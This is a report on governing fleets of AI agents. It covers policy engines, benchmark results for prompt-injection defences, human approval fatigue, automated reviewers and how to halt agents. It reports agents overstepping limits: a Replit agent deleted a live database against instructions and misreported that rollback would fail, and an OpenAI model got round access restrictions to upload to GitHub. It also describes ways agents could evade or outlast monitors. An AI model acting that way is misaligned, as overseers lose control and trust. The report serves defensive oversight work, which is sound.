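For the email, v = 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. If Letter had proposed adding a note to the claim file instead, the data policy would have returned 0, and the combined score would have been 0.2.

### What the engine does with the score

The engine compares the score with thresholds set by the company, then passes the action, blocks it and ends the task, or steers the agent. Steering means pausing the task while the engine adds a hint to the agent's context, asks a person for approval or alerts someone. If the insurer passes anything below 0.3 and blocks anything above 0.8, the score for Letter's email falls in between, so the engine will steer Letter. It might add a hint to leave out the claimant's medical details.

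With these two policies, however, the revised email would score slightly higher than the original. The data policy depends on what Letter has read, not on what the email contains, and the hint has added a step, so v = 1 − 0.4 × 0.79 = 0.684. A person's approval would not lower the score either, because neither policy checks for one. Kaptein and colleagues expect that scores may fall after steering, since the engine evaluates the updated path, but that happens only if the policies allow for it. The insurer could, for instance, have the data policy return 0 once a person has approved that exact letter.

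Tallam proposes a longer list of responses: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until a condition is met, or roll it back. Modifying the action would suit this case, because the control plane could remove a medical attachment and send the rest.

### Rules that need facts about other agents

Some violations don't show up in any one agent's path. At the bank with an information barrier, suppose the advisory agent reads a file on a pending deal and then asks a research agent for help. The research agent never opened the file, so its own path looks harmless. The shared facts make the connection:

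1. When the advisory agent reads the deal file, the engine records an "advisory side" tag in a ledger that covers the whole fleet.
2. When the advisory agent delegates to the research agent, the engine records the delegation and carries the tag over.
3. The research agent proposes a call to the trading agent.
4. The barrier policy finds the tag, recognises that the trading agent is on the other side, and returns 1. Any single score of 1 makes the combined score 1, so the engine blocks the call.

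Kaptein and colleagues consider it an unsolved design problem how much information should return to the first agent when a delegated task ends. They would return at least the highest sensitivity reached and any barrier tags. Timing is also a problem in the implementation they describe, a product of the company Kyvvu, because updates to the shared facts take a moment to reach every part of the system. If many agents act at once, one of them may cross the barrier before its tag arrives.

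### A risk budget for the fleet

The model also sets a limit for the fleet as a whole. The company tries to get as much value as possible from its agents' tasks while keeping the expected sum of their final scores within a budget, B. If staying within the budget were the only aim, the best policy would be to block everything. If 1,000 running tasks have final scores of 0.0001 each, they use up a budget of 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues interpret this as tolerating an expected 0.1 tasks in violation at any moment, a figure that a risk officer could compare with the company's exposure to regulators.

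The example policies assign values far too large for the budget. A task that ended with Letter's email would use almost seven times the budget by itself. The step policy alone gives 0.2 to any task that ends after 20 steps, so 1,000 such tasks would total 200, or 2,000 times the budget, even if every one was harmless.

The budget also counts only the score at a task's last step. If Letter sends the email and then adds a note to the claim file, the task ends with a score of 0.21, and the total omits the 0.68. A company using the budget would do better to count the riskiest action that each task carried out.

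Even if the scores are perfectly accurate, the expected number of violations doesn't show how likely they are to happen together. If the 1,000 tasks are independent, there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one goes wrong. If they all share an AI model with the same rare fault, there might be a one in 10,000 chance that all 1,000 go wrong together. Both fleets use exactly 0.1 of the budget, but the second could suffer a disaster. The model also has no rule for choosing which tasks to stop when the budget runs out.

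### Are the scores really probabilities?

The combining formula is exact only if the violations are independent. If every email that violated the step policy also violated the data policy, the chance of at least one violation would be 0.6. If no email violated both, it would be 0.8. The insurer's 0.68 falls between the two, and it has no evidence for choosing that figure.

The error grows as companies add rules. If two teams each write the same data policy, Letter's email scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84 on those two rules, and the engine blocks it although the risk has not changed. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 combine to 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues warn about this effect and recommend that companies first run new policies in a mode that records scores without acting on them.

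A more basic problem is that dividing 3 by 5 does not measure how often emails sent after reading such data break the insurer's policy. It would be a coincidence if 60 percent of them did. To find the real share, people would have to judge a large sample of past emails. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that not enough records have been labelled this way yet, and Kyvvu's product treats its scores as signs of severity. An insurer could reasonably use the numbers to rank actions for attention, but without an experiment to support them, it should not tell its board that it expects 0.1 violations.

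Most of these problems disappear if every policy answers yes or no, as Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to do in practice. The combined score is then 1 if the action breaks any rule and 0 otherwise. The systems that researchers have measured also return verdicts instead of probabilities, so their results bear on the more useful part of the model, the idea that a rule should take the path into account.

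### How well do such rules work?

Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, an engine that records which events could have influenced each action. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of mock banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. Agents running on GPT-4o attempted 97 ordinary tasks and faced 949 attacks, in five rounds. In the runs below, the software also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

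| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A list of permitted tools for each task | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| Rules on where an action's details came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The last rule, from an earlier system called FIDES, has the same defect as Letter's data policy. Once the agent has read the wrong thing, both treat almost everything it does next as suspect. The rules on where details came from are more selective. They can still allow a payment after the agent has read an untrusted email, if the user asked for the payment and the payee came from an acceptable source. Even so, they prevented the agents from completing a quarter of the tasks they would otherwise have finished. A simple list of tools prevented far fewer tasks and stopped most of the attacks,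 so it may be the better choice for agents that cannot do much damage.

The results looked better in a system with several agents. Palumbo and colleagues required each of five agents that search US drug labels for side effects to get a supervisor's approval in the same session before querying the database. The policy engine cut unauthorised queries from 40 in 15 runs to none, and the agents still got all 15 answers right. The average run took 67 seconds instead of 59, mostly because agents that were refused had to ask for approval and try again.

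Enforcing a rule can even increase the number of tasks completed, if breaking the rule would ruin the task. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied simulated airline customer service, where the booking system will cancel a ticket even if the airline's policy forbids it. They added four fixed checks before any change to a booking. With the checks, an agent using the small model GPT-4o-mini completed 42.0 percent of its tasks, up from 29.6 percent, and a larger repeat gave almost the same gain. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, though they ran that test only once. Most of the checks needed only the current booking record, so a company may get much of the benefit before it tracks any paths.

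The overall gain hid a bad rule. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the benchmark's correct solution and found that the check on cancellations was right in all 161 actions it blocked, while the check on baggage was wrong in 40 of 42. A company has no set of correct solutions for its own work, so someone has to review a sample of refusals for every rule, including rules that seem to be helping.

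### Writing rules for tasks nobody planned

Letter does the same job every evening, so the insurer can write rules for it in advance. An assistant that takes any request is harder to govern, because it needs to send money when someone asks it to refund last week's payment, but not when someone asks for a summary of the inbox.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors mostly work at Google, has a language model write a new policy for each task. The model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker's email cannot influence the rules. For the refund, the policy would make the agent list the transactions first, then allow a payment only if the list includes the payee as a sender and also includes the amount. Fixed software enforces most of the policy, but some rules need a language model to judge meaning.

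For their security test, they assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and looked for any sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal without breaking the policy. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of attacks, against 83 to 87 percent for a list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where the attacks used tools that the task itself needed, the policies ruled out 65 percent in the full test, against 32 percent for the list. Most of the remaining attacks worked through the content of a message or file, which is hard to check with a fixed rule.

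The agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did without a policy. That is a much smaller loss than FORGE's, but the two tests used different models, so the policies may not account for all of the difference. Refusals were rare on AgentDojo, with 54 in 388 runs, but 11 of the 20 runs with at least one refusal failed. In one kind of failure, a policy might require "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the request, when the database listed "London Luxury". Agents recovered more easily on the longer tasks, where they resolved 84 percent of refusals within one retry.

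The checks themselves add almost no delay. Fixed checks took less than a millisecond in Tiffany and colleagues' tests, as did the typical decision in FORGE's customer service tests. Writing the policy took much longer, an average of 148 seconds for each Toolathlon task, and total time rose from 548 to 679 seconds. Each refusal also made the agent think again, which added about 7 to 11 seconds. For agents with settled jobs, companies can avoid the policy-writing delay by writing the rules once.

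### When the engine has the wrong facts

The engine can judge the email to Tom only if it knows that the report is internal and that Tom is an outsider. Wu and Gong's own engine, Sentinel, looks these facts up in a map of the company's people and documents. In a test on recorded runs from their five models, it missed 37 of 304 violations and raised five false alarms in 599 runs. For this test, Sentinel had a complete map, which few companies have.

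In a separate test, where Sentinel had caught every violation with the full map, they then removed entries at random. Sentinel caught an average of 87 percent of violations with 90 percent of the people and documents left, and 52 percent with half left. Removing just one well-connected outside contact reduced detection by 23 percentage points, and removing the labels that separate internal from external reduced it to 40 percent. A company building such a map should probably start with those labels and with the outsiders its agents write to most often. Sentinel raised no false alarms at any stage, so an operator who watched only for wrongful refusals would not have noticed that it was missing more violations.

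Missing facts can also make an engine too strict. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded AgentDojo runs against general rules, such as one that flags any payment without an earlier approval. The rules flagged 70.1 percent of successful attacks, but also 29.3 percent of ordinary runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the payment rule flagged every payment. A more specific rule, which flagged only payments to people who had not appeared in earlier account data, reduced false alarms in the banking tasks from 44 to 24 percent, but it also caught fewer attacks, 70 percent instead of 79.

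Attackers can tamper with the history too. Kekatos and colleagues planted a single line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker's account. In 94 percent of the banking runs that the payee rule had flagged, this made the payment look legitimate. They fixed this by trusting only the results of lookups that the agent had actually made, which did not reduce detection or increase false alarms. The fix would not help if the attacker controlled the directory.

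### Going round the engine

A policy engine can enforce a rule only if every relevant action has to pass through it. Kaptein and colleagues call this enforced compliance, and they call compliance voluntary if the agent could act without asking the engine. In Kyvvu's product, as in Oswal and Cadeddu's, agents ask the engine before they act, so compliance is enforced only if something else prevents them from acting without permission.

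FORGE covers the tool calls and web requests that pass through the software it monitors, so an agent that writes its own code may escape it. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules in the operating system, where a script's actions are also visible. The system outperformed other enforcement methods mainly in tests where the agent acted through a script or concealed what it was doing. Letter doesn't need to write code, so the insurer can withhold that ability.

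An agent might also reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each score below the threshold. Kaptein and colleagues assumed in March 2026 that agents do not plan around the rules like this, though they called the assumption fragile. Agents can be persistent. Tiffany and colleagues cite one that, after a web search found nothing, collected a site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. An engine could try to score an agent's likely later steps as well as its next one, but predicting those would probably require another language model, which would reintroduce the unpredictability that fixed rules were meant to avoid.

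Finally, an agent's reply to its user usually involves no tool call, so an engine that checks only tool calls does not check the reply. Palumbo and colleagues found that, excluding attacks whose actions FORGE had blocked, all the attacks that still succeeded on AgentDojo worked through the agent's final reply. This matters little for Letter, which communicates only by email. If the insurer let an agent chat with claimants, each reply would be a message to an outsider and would have to go through the engine too.

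## Which actions should a person approve, and does approval work at scale?

When a proposed action is neither clearly safe nor clearly forbidden, a policy engine can pause the task and ask a person for approval. Kaptein and colleagues argue for doing this selectively, because a fleet can generate more requests than people can properly review. The company has to decide which actions a person should review and needs to know how often that person would notice a bad one.

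### Sorting actions by risk

According to an IMDA case study, Dayos, which builds agents for business software, assessed each type of IT request before letting an agent handle any. It asked how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the agent's work at each step.

The answer to the second question can change over time. If the insurer's Document agent writes a wrong amount in the claim file, anyone can correct it during the afternoon. Once the Letter agent has read the file and emailed the claimant, a correction comes too late. IMDA similarly warns about changes that trigger obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

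The third question is easy to forget. Suppose the Fraud agent clears a claim after comparing it with 10,000 others. A person with five minutes to review the claim cannot repeat that comparison, so requiring their approval would delay the claim without adding much safety. The insurer would do better to limit what the agent can clear, or not send it such claims.

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement:

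- A person approves every action.
- A person approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time.
- A person approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount.
- Nobody approves actions in advance, though someone may audit them later.

It makes sense to assign these levels to actions rather than whole agents. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reads files without asking but by default needs approval to edit them. That approval lasts for one session. Approval for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) is permanent for that project or command, but a suspicious variation triggers a new request. IMDA also recommends requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

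### Where three companies draw the line

Dayos used its three questions to sort its own IT tickets into tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket once the employee who raised it confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Updates to the list of ledger accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
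| 3 | 10% | Production releases, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

No engineer takes part in the first tier, but a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's actions every two weeks. Dayos reports that the agent replaced a ticketing product that cost $121,000 a year in licences. The case study gives no error rates, so it does not show whether actions are assigned to the right tiers.

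Dayos counts every first-tier action as reversible, which looks doubtful for access requests. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but the employee may already have read the files. The employee's confirmation is no safeguard either, because the employee wanted the access. A company that copies the scheme should probably divide access requests by the sensitivity of the data.

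MSD assigns agents to five levels of agency based on what they can do, what data they can reach and how closely people oversee them. Before release, agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and higher ones go to the company's technical architects and, where appropriate, through further testing. MSD will not enable the highest levels until it finishes building software that enforces rules while the agents run, so it evidently does not expect human monitoring to be enough.

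The private bank at Singapore's OCBC has to document how its customers became wealthy. Agents extract figures from tax filings, company reports and property documents, then draft a memo and check it. They start only when a set workflow triggers them. People check the financial evidence partway through and decide whether to approve the final memo.

This arrangement is cautious, but it depends on people reading the drafts critically. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) discusses anchoring, the tendency of people to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own opinion. A reviewer could guard against this by estimating the customer's income from the documents before opening the draft, though that would take up some of the time the agents save.

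### Do people catch the errors?

Automation bias and approval fatigue make approval less reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well before. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to what they are approving.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal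 rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own code was at risk. People protecting their own systems might review requests more carefully, though they also admit to lapses. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

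People outside the software industry did better in an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the excessive ones. For a second group, a language model let eight routine actions through and sent the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven excessive actions, but participants blocked only 53.9 percent of the seven. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help. In the first group, 88 percent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

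Errors are harder to catch when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short programs with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew were basic. They fixed the defect in 10 of 36 such tasks in the first round, and in 18 of 35 after seeing their results. In 79 percent of the failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

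Skill in the programming language helped participants catch defects, but experience with AI agents did not. A visible failure also seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

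### How many reviewers would a fleet need?

Suppose a company has 500 agents and each takes 200 actions a day, or 100,000 in total. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on requests has 360 minutes, so:

reviewers = requests per day × minutes per request ÷ 360

Reviewing every action at five minutes each would take 1,389 people, almost three for every agent. The company could instead require approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and the model labeled 0.8 percent of them irreversible. At that rate, the company would have 800 approval requests a day.

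| Time per request | Hours of review per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1.8 | 1 |
| 5.8 minutes | 77 | 13 |
| 10.8 minutes | 144 | 24 |

The first row uses the average pace of Yan's participants who approved every action. The other two use times from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants averaged 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the hidden defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it. Those times cover whole programming tasks, so they are only a rough guide to reviewing one action. Still, a company that hires 13 reviewers may be staffing for a pace at which people miss problems.

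If one percent of the 800 requests are bad, reviewers as alert as Yan's would let through about three a day, and reviewers like Anthropic's testers would let through about seven. Requests may also arrive all at once. If Letter sends 300 of them at six in the evening, 13 reviewers spending 5.8 minutes on each request would need more than two hours to clear the queue. IMDA advises refusing actions by default when no supervisor can be reached, so agents may sit idle at a company with too few reviewers.

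The choice of agent also affects how much work people must review. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of the first system's work and 29.6 percent of the second's. A buyer who compared only accuracy would not have known that the first needed about a third more review staff.

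### Making requests fewer and clearer

IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk obvious, without long logs. CodeBuddy, for example, explains a complicated backup command in plain language and adds that the command will not change the original database.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each to test how much presentation matters when people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser. With the usual long record of steps, participants missed small but important errors. One participant wanted a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two.

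The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could easily miss a moderate improvement in accuracy, but its results suggest that clearer approval requests will do more to save time than to catch errors.

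The pizza order also shows the danger of relying on the agent's own account. The consultancy Bain recommends checking that account against the systems the agent touched. For the insurer's Payment agent, the approval request could show the amount and payee from the actual transfer call beside those in the claim.

Salerno and colleagues advise designers to show whether an action can be undone, and to let people reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. A company can reduce the risk of fatigue leading to permanent permission by making such rules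 expire.

### Testing the reviewers

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, how long they take to decide, and which reviewers differ sharply from the rest.

Override rates and response times are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If an agent is right 98 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer and one who rejects two percent of requests at random will have the same override rate. A long response time may mean that the reviewer read carefully or was away from their desk. These measures can help a company decide which reviewers' work to examine, but they do not show whether those reviewers made the right decisions.

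Planted test cases come closer to showing that. The company occasionally inserts a request that a reviewer should refuse and ensures that approving it has no effect, as Anthropic did in its experiment. If one percent of the 800 daily requests are planted, reviewers will see 160 in 20 working days. If they catch 128, the detection rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about six points. Each of the 13 reviewers would see only about 12 planted requests, which gives a margin of more than 20 points, so the test can assess the team but is too imprecise to rank its members.

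*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, cautions that tests with planted errors can overstate how many real errors people catch. Planted errors may be more obvious than real ones. People also tend to miss things they rarely see, and planting makes errors less rare. That may keep reviewers more alert, which is a benefit, but it also means they would score lower without the planted errors.

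For reversible actions, a company can skip approval and audit a sample afterwards, as Dayos does. If auditors check n randomly chosen actions and find no errors, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. *Counting the Bandages* uses this method to put the rate below 2.1 percent after 140 clean audits. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean audits.

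The rule assumes that auditors notice every error in the work they review. If they notice half, 140 clean audits show only that the error rate is below about 4.3 percent. Audits therefore work best for frequent, minor mistakes and are a poor way to rule out a rare disaster.

### Automated reviewers

Having another model review the commands has produced the most striking results of any remedy. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on the same dangerous commands it had shown the testers. The reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 percent, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. In August 2026 Anthropic began making automated review the default for individual and team plans, but left it optional at first for large companies.

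Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different tasks, and because a model did the grading.

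Automated reviewers also make mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's reviewer with attacks designed to evade it. The reviewer missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were harder to judge than ordinary work, but a determined attacker can keep trying. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval by a user who may be approving by habit. If the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent, both may also miss the same problems.

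Too many refusals would also be a problem. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines, and that users are interrupted in about 7 percent of chats. After a block, the agent can often find another way to proceed. Neither figure shows how many blocks were justified.

Both companies' reviewers check coding agents, and they can recognise many dangerous commands from their text. But a letter offering $40,000 looks normal if the reviewer can't look up the claim. Even for code, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

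### Approving plans or limits instead

A person could approve the agent's plan once instead of approving 40 separate actions. For high-stakes or irreversible actions, Bain recommends that the agent state its plan and have a person confirm it before acting. Claude Code's users seem to take plans more seriously, since they reject 39 percent of them but only 3 percent of individual requests. These rejections don't show that users were spotting dangers, however, because many may have wanted the work done differently.

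The main objection is that the person approves the plan before the agent has gathered the facts. "Read the claim file and write to the claimant" is a reasonable plan for Letter. The approver cannot know that the file will contain a fraudster's hidden instructions, and Letter may depart from the plan after reading them.

Limits avoid part of this problem because software can enforce them whatever the agent reads. The insurer might let Letter send up to 300 letters a night if every amount matches the claims system and none exceeds $5,000. A person would then see only the exceptions.

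Yan's experiment gives some reason for caution. A third group of participants set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the excessive behaviour than the group that reviewed every action. It received fewer requests, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but the total time saved was too small to be sure of.

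Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions that those rules sent back to them. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the excessive actions they covered. Yan recruited some participants for this group alone, so the comparison was not fully randomized. The result is mainly evidence against rules that postpone the decision, and a company can have specialists write firmer rules and test them before use.

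Some users now watch for trouble instead of approving actions. In its February study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. But these figures don't show that users were catching dangerous actions, because the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing information or corrections, or because the agent was slow or doing too much. Watching also helps less when an action takes effect immediately. Someone who notices a mistake halfway through Letter's evening run can stop the remaining letters but cannot recall the ones claimants have already received.

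## How is a fleet stopped, and what have incidents shown?

Suppose the insurer's Letter agent is halfway through its 300 emails when a clerk spots an offer of $40,000 that should have been $4,000. Switching Letter off would stop the remaining emails, but a proper halt also has to correct the amount in the claim file, preserve the information that explains the mistake, which switching Letter off might erase, and prevent the timer from starting Letter again the next evening.

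### What a halt has to do

The quickest way to stop an agent is to refuse its next action. Oswal and Cadeddu's control plane checks the state of a kill switch before it authorises anything. Every request waits for this check, so it must be very fast. They add that operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch. But the check cannot interrupt an action that has already begun. If an agent has started a script that deletes 10,000 files, the script will carry on unless someone also stops the machine or container it runs on.

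Revoking an agent's credentials takes longer. If they last five minutes and the insurer stops renewing them, the agent can keep working for up to five minutes, or about two and a half on average. Some systems check a credential only when a connection opens, so someone has to close the open connections too. But revocation also works on an agent that has found a way round the control plane, so it makes sense to do both.

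The halt must also reach any agents working on the halted agent's behalf. In the earlier invoice example, the purchasing agent authorized the payment agent to pay $4,000 within ten minutes, and stopping the purchasing agent does not cancel that authority. If every delegated request carries the identifier of the original task, the control plane can refuse all requests with that identifier while the payment agent continues to pay other invoices. Agents connected only by a file need a different remedy, because a stopped agent's mistakes stay in the file. The insurer should quarantine everything the Document agent has written to the claim file since the fault began.

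Stopping a fleet will leave some transactions half finished. Temporal's *See what's happening. Control what happens next* gives the example of an order where the payment succeeded but fulfilment never started. Temporal sells software that records each completed step, so an operator can see where the work stopped. The operator then has to finish the transaction, reverse it or leave it for a person to sort out. If the insurer's Payment agent stops after sending a bank transfer but before marking the claim as paid, it may pay again when it restarts. A unique reference on each payment would let the bank reject the duplicate.

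Rollback returns data to an earlier state. If the insurer restores last night's copy of the claim file, however, it also loses every correct change that staff and other agents made today. It may be better to reverse only the faulty agent's changes, which is possible if the records show who made each one. Neither method can recall a letter already sent, and the insurer may have to honour the offer in it.

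Before shutting an agent down, someone should copy its logs and working memory, because its reasons for an action may exist only in the text it was using at the time. They should store the copy where the agents cannot write to it.

### Stopping one agent or a whole class

Stopping one agent works when the company knows which one is at fault. If a bad model update has affected the Document and Fraud agents, the insurer needs to stop every agent on that version of the model, including any it has not yet seen misbehave. It can do this in one step only if the registry lists each agent's model and the kill switch can stop a class of agents as well as a named one.

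When a company doesn't yet know the cause of an incident, it can stop all its agents from using a particular capability. OpenAI did this in July 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. The insurer could similarly block outgoing mail for every agent until it finds the one sending wrong amounts.

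A broad halt also stops harmless work, and possibly safeguards such as the limit alerts at the simulated bank. Quarantine is milder. The agent keeps running and can still read, but a person must release its messages and changes. This suits an agent whose behaviour is odd but not clearly harmful. It is too weak if reading is itself the danger, for instance when the agent may be collecting customers' medical records.

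### How much can happen in 35 seconds?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release, and its *Control Room* describes the central system that stops its research jobs. According to OpenAI, the system stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is also designed to stop output if it goes down itself.

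A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 agents that each act every five seconds takes 200 actions a second, so a 35-second delay allows 200 × 35 = 7,000 more actions. The table compares this with other delays, including one in a rule OpenAI announced in August. Under that rule, staff who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

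| Cause of the delay | Time | Further actions |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing actions already under way | Up to 5 seconds | Up to 1,000 |
| A halt as fast as OpenAI's limit | 35 seconds | 7,000 |
| Waiting for five-minute credentials to expire | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 60,000 |
| Investigating an alert for as long as OpenAI's rule allows | 30 minutes | 360,000 |

Most of those actions would probably be harmless. Anthropic found that 0.8 percent of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, about 56 of the 7,000 actions would be irreversible, as would almost 2,900 of the 360,000.

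The 35 seconds run from when someone decides to stop the job to when the model stops producing output. They don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act, and a payment order that an agent has already sent to the bank will still go through. Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, which is a more uniform environment than a company with agents on eleven vendors' platforms.

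In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop an advanced model in the middle of a task, as The Next Web reported. For the insurer, this means having someone on duty every evening who is allowed to stop Letter without first asking a manager.

### Working without the agents

A halt can last weeks. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. A company that stopped its claims agents for that long would need people to handle the claims.

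Suppose the insurer's agents process 300 claims a day and its staff can process 60 by hand. Ten working days without the agents leave a backlog of 2,400 claims. The agents could process these quickly after restarting, but people still have to approve the payments. If they can handle only 30 extra claims a day, the backlog will last 80 working days, or about four months. Staff may also process fewer than 60 claims a day if the employees who used to assess them have left. A company should therefore decide in advance which claims come first, and have staff process some claims by hand often enough to remember how.

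A drill can test the halt and the manual work together. The insurer might stop its Letter and Payment agents one afternoon with a test payment half finished, then check whether the last action came when it should have, whether the logs survived and whether the restart caused any duplicate payments. It should time how long staff take to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agents, because each delay has a different remedy.

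The company also has to decide when to restart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says a full investigation into why agents misbehaved could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. It would need to check, for example, whether the planned remedies address the cause. Few companies could wait that long, so a partial restart is more realistic. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should have to document its safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A shorter version would suit the insurer, with one page stating what went wrong, what has changed and which limits apply until the next review.

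### Two coding agents and two deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. His instruction was only text in a conversation, and nothing prevented the agent from reaching the database.

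Lemkin discovered the loss himself. The agent then reported that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, its wrong answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

The second case is disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved in a 13-hour disruption to an Amazon Web Services system in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error, saying that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It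 also said that the disruption affected one service in one region. Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can make a poor choice that would have done no damage with narrower permissions. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to emphasise the permissions, but they are also the easiest part for a company running agents to fix.

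### An agent that kept trying

During a limited internal release at OpenAI, a model built to work for long periods got round restrictions on outside access and uploaded its work to GitHub. According to OpenAI, it spent an hour finding a way to do so, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI concludes that checking individual actions is no longer enough to follow what an agent is trying to do over hours or days.

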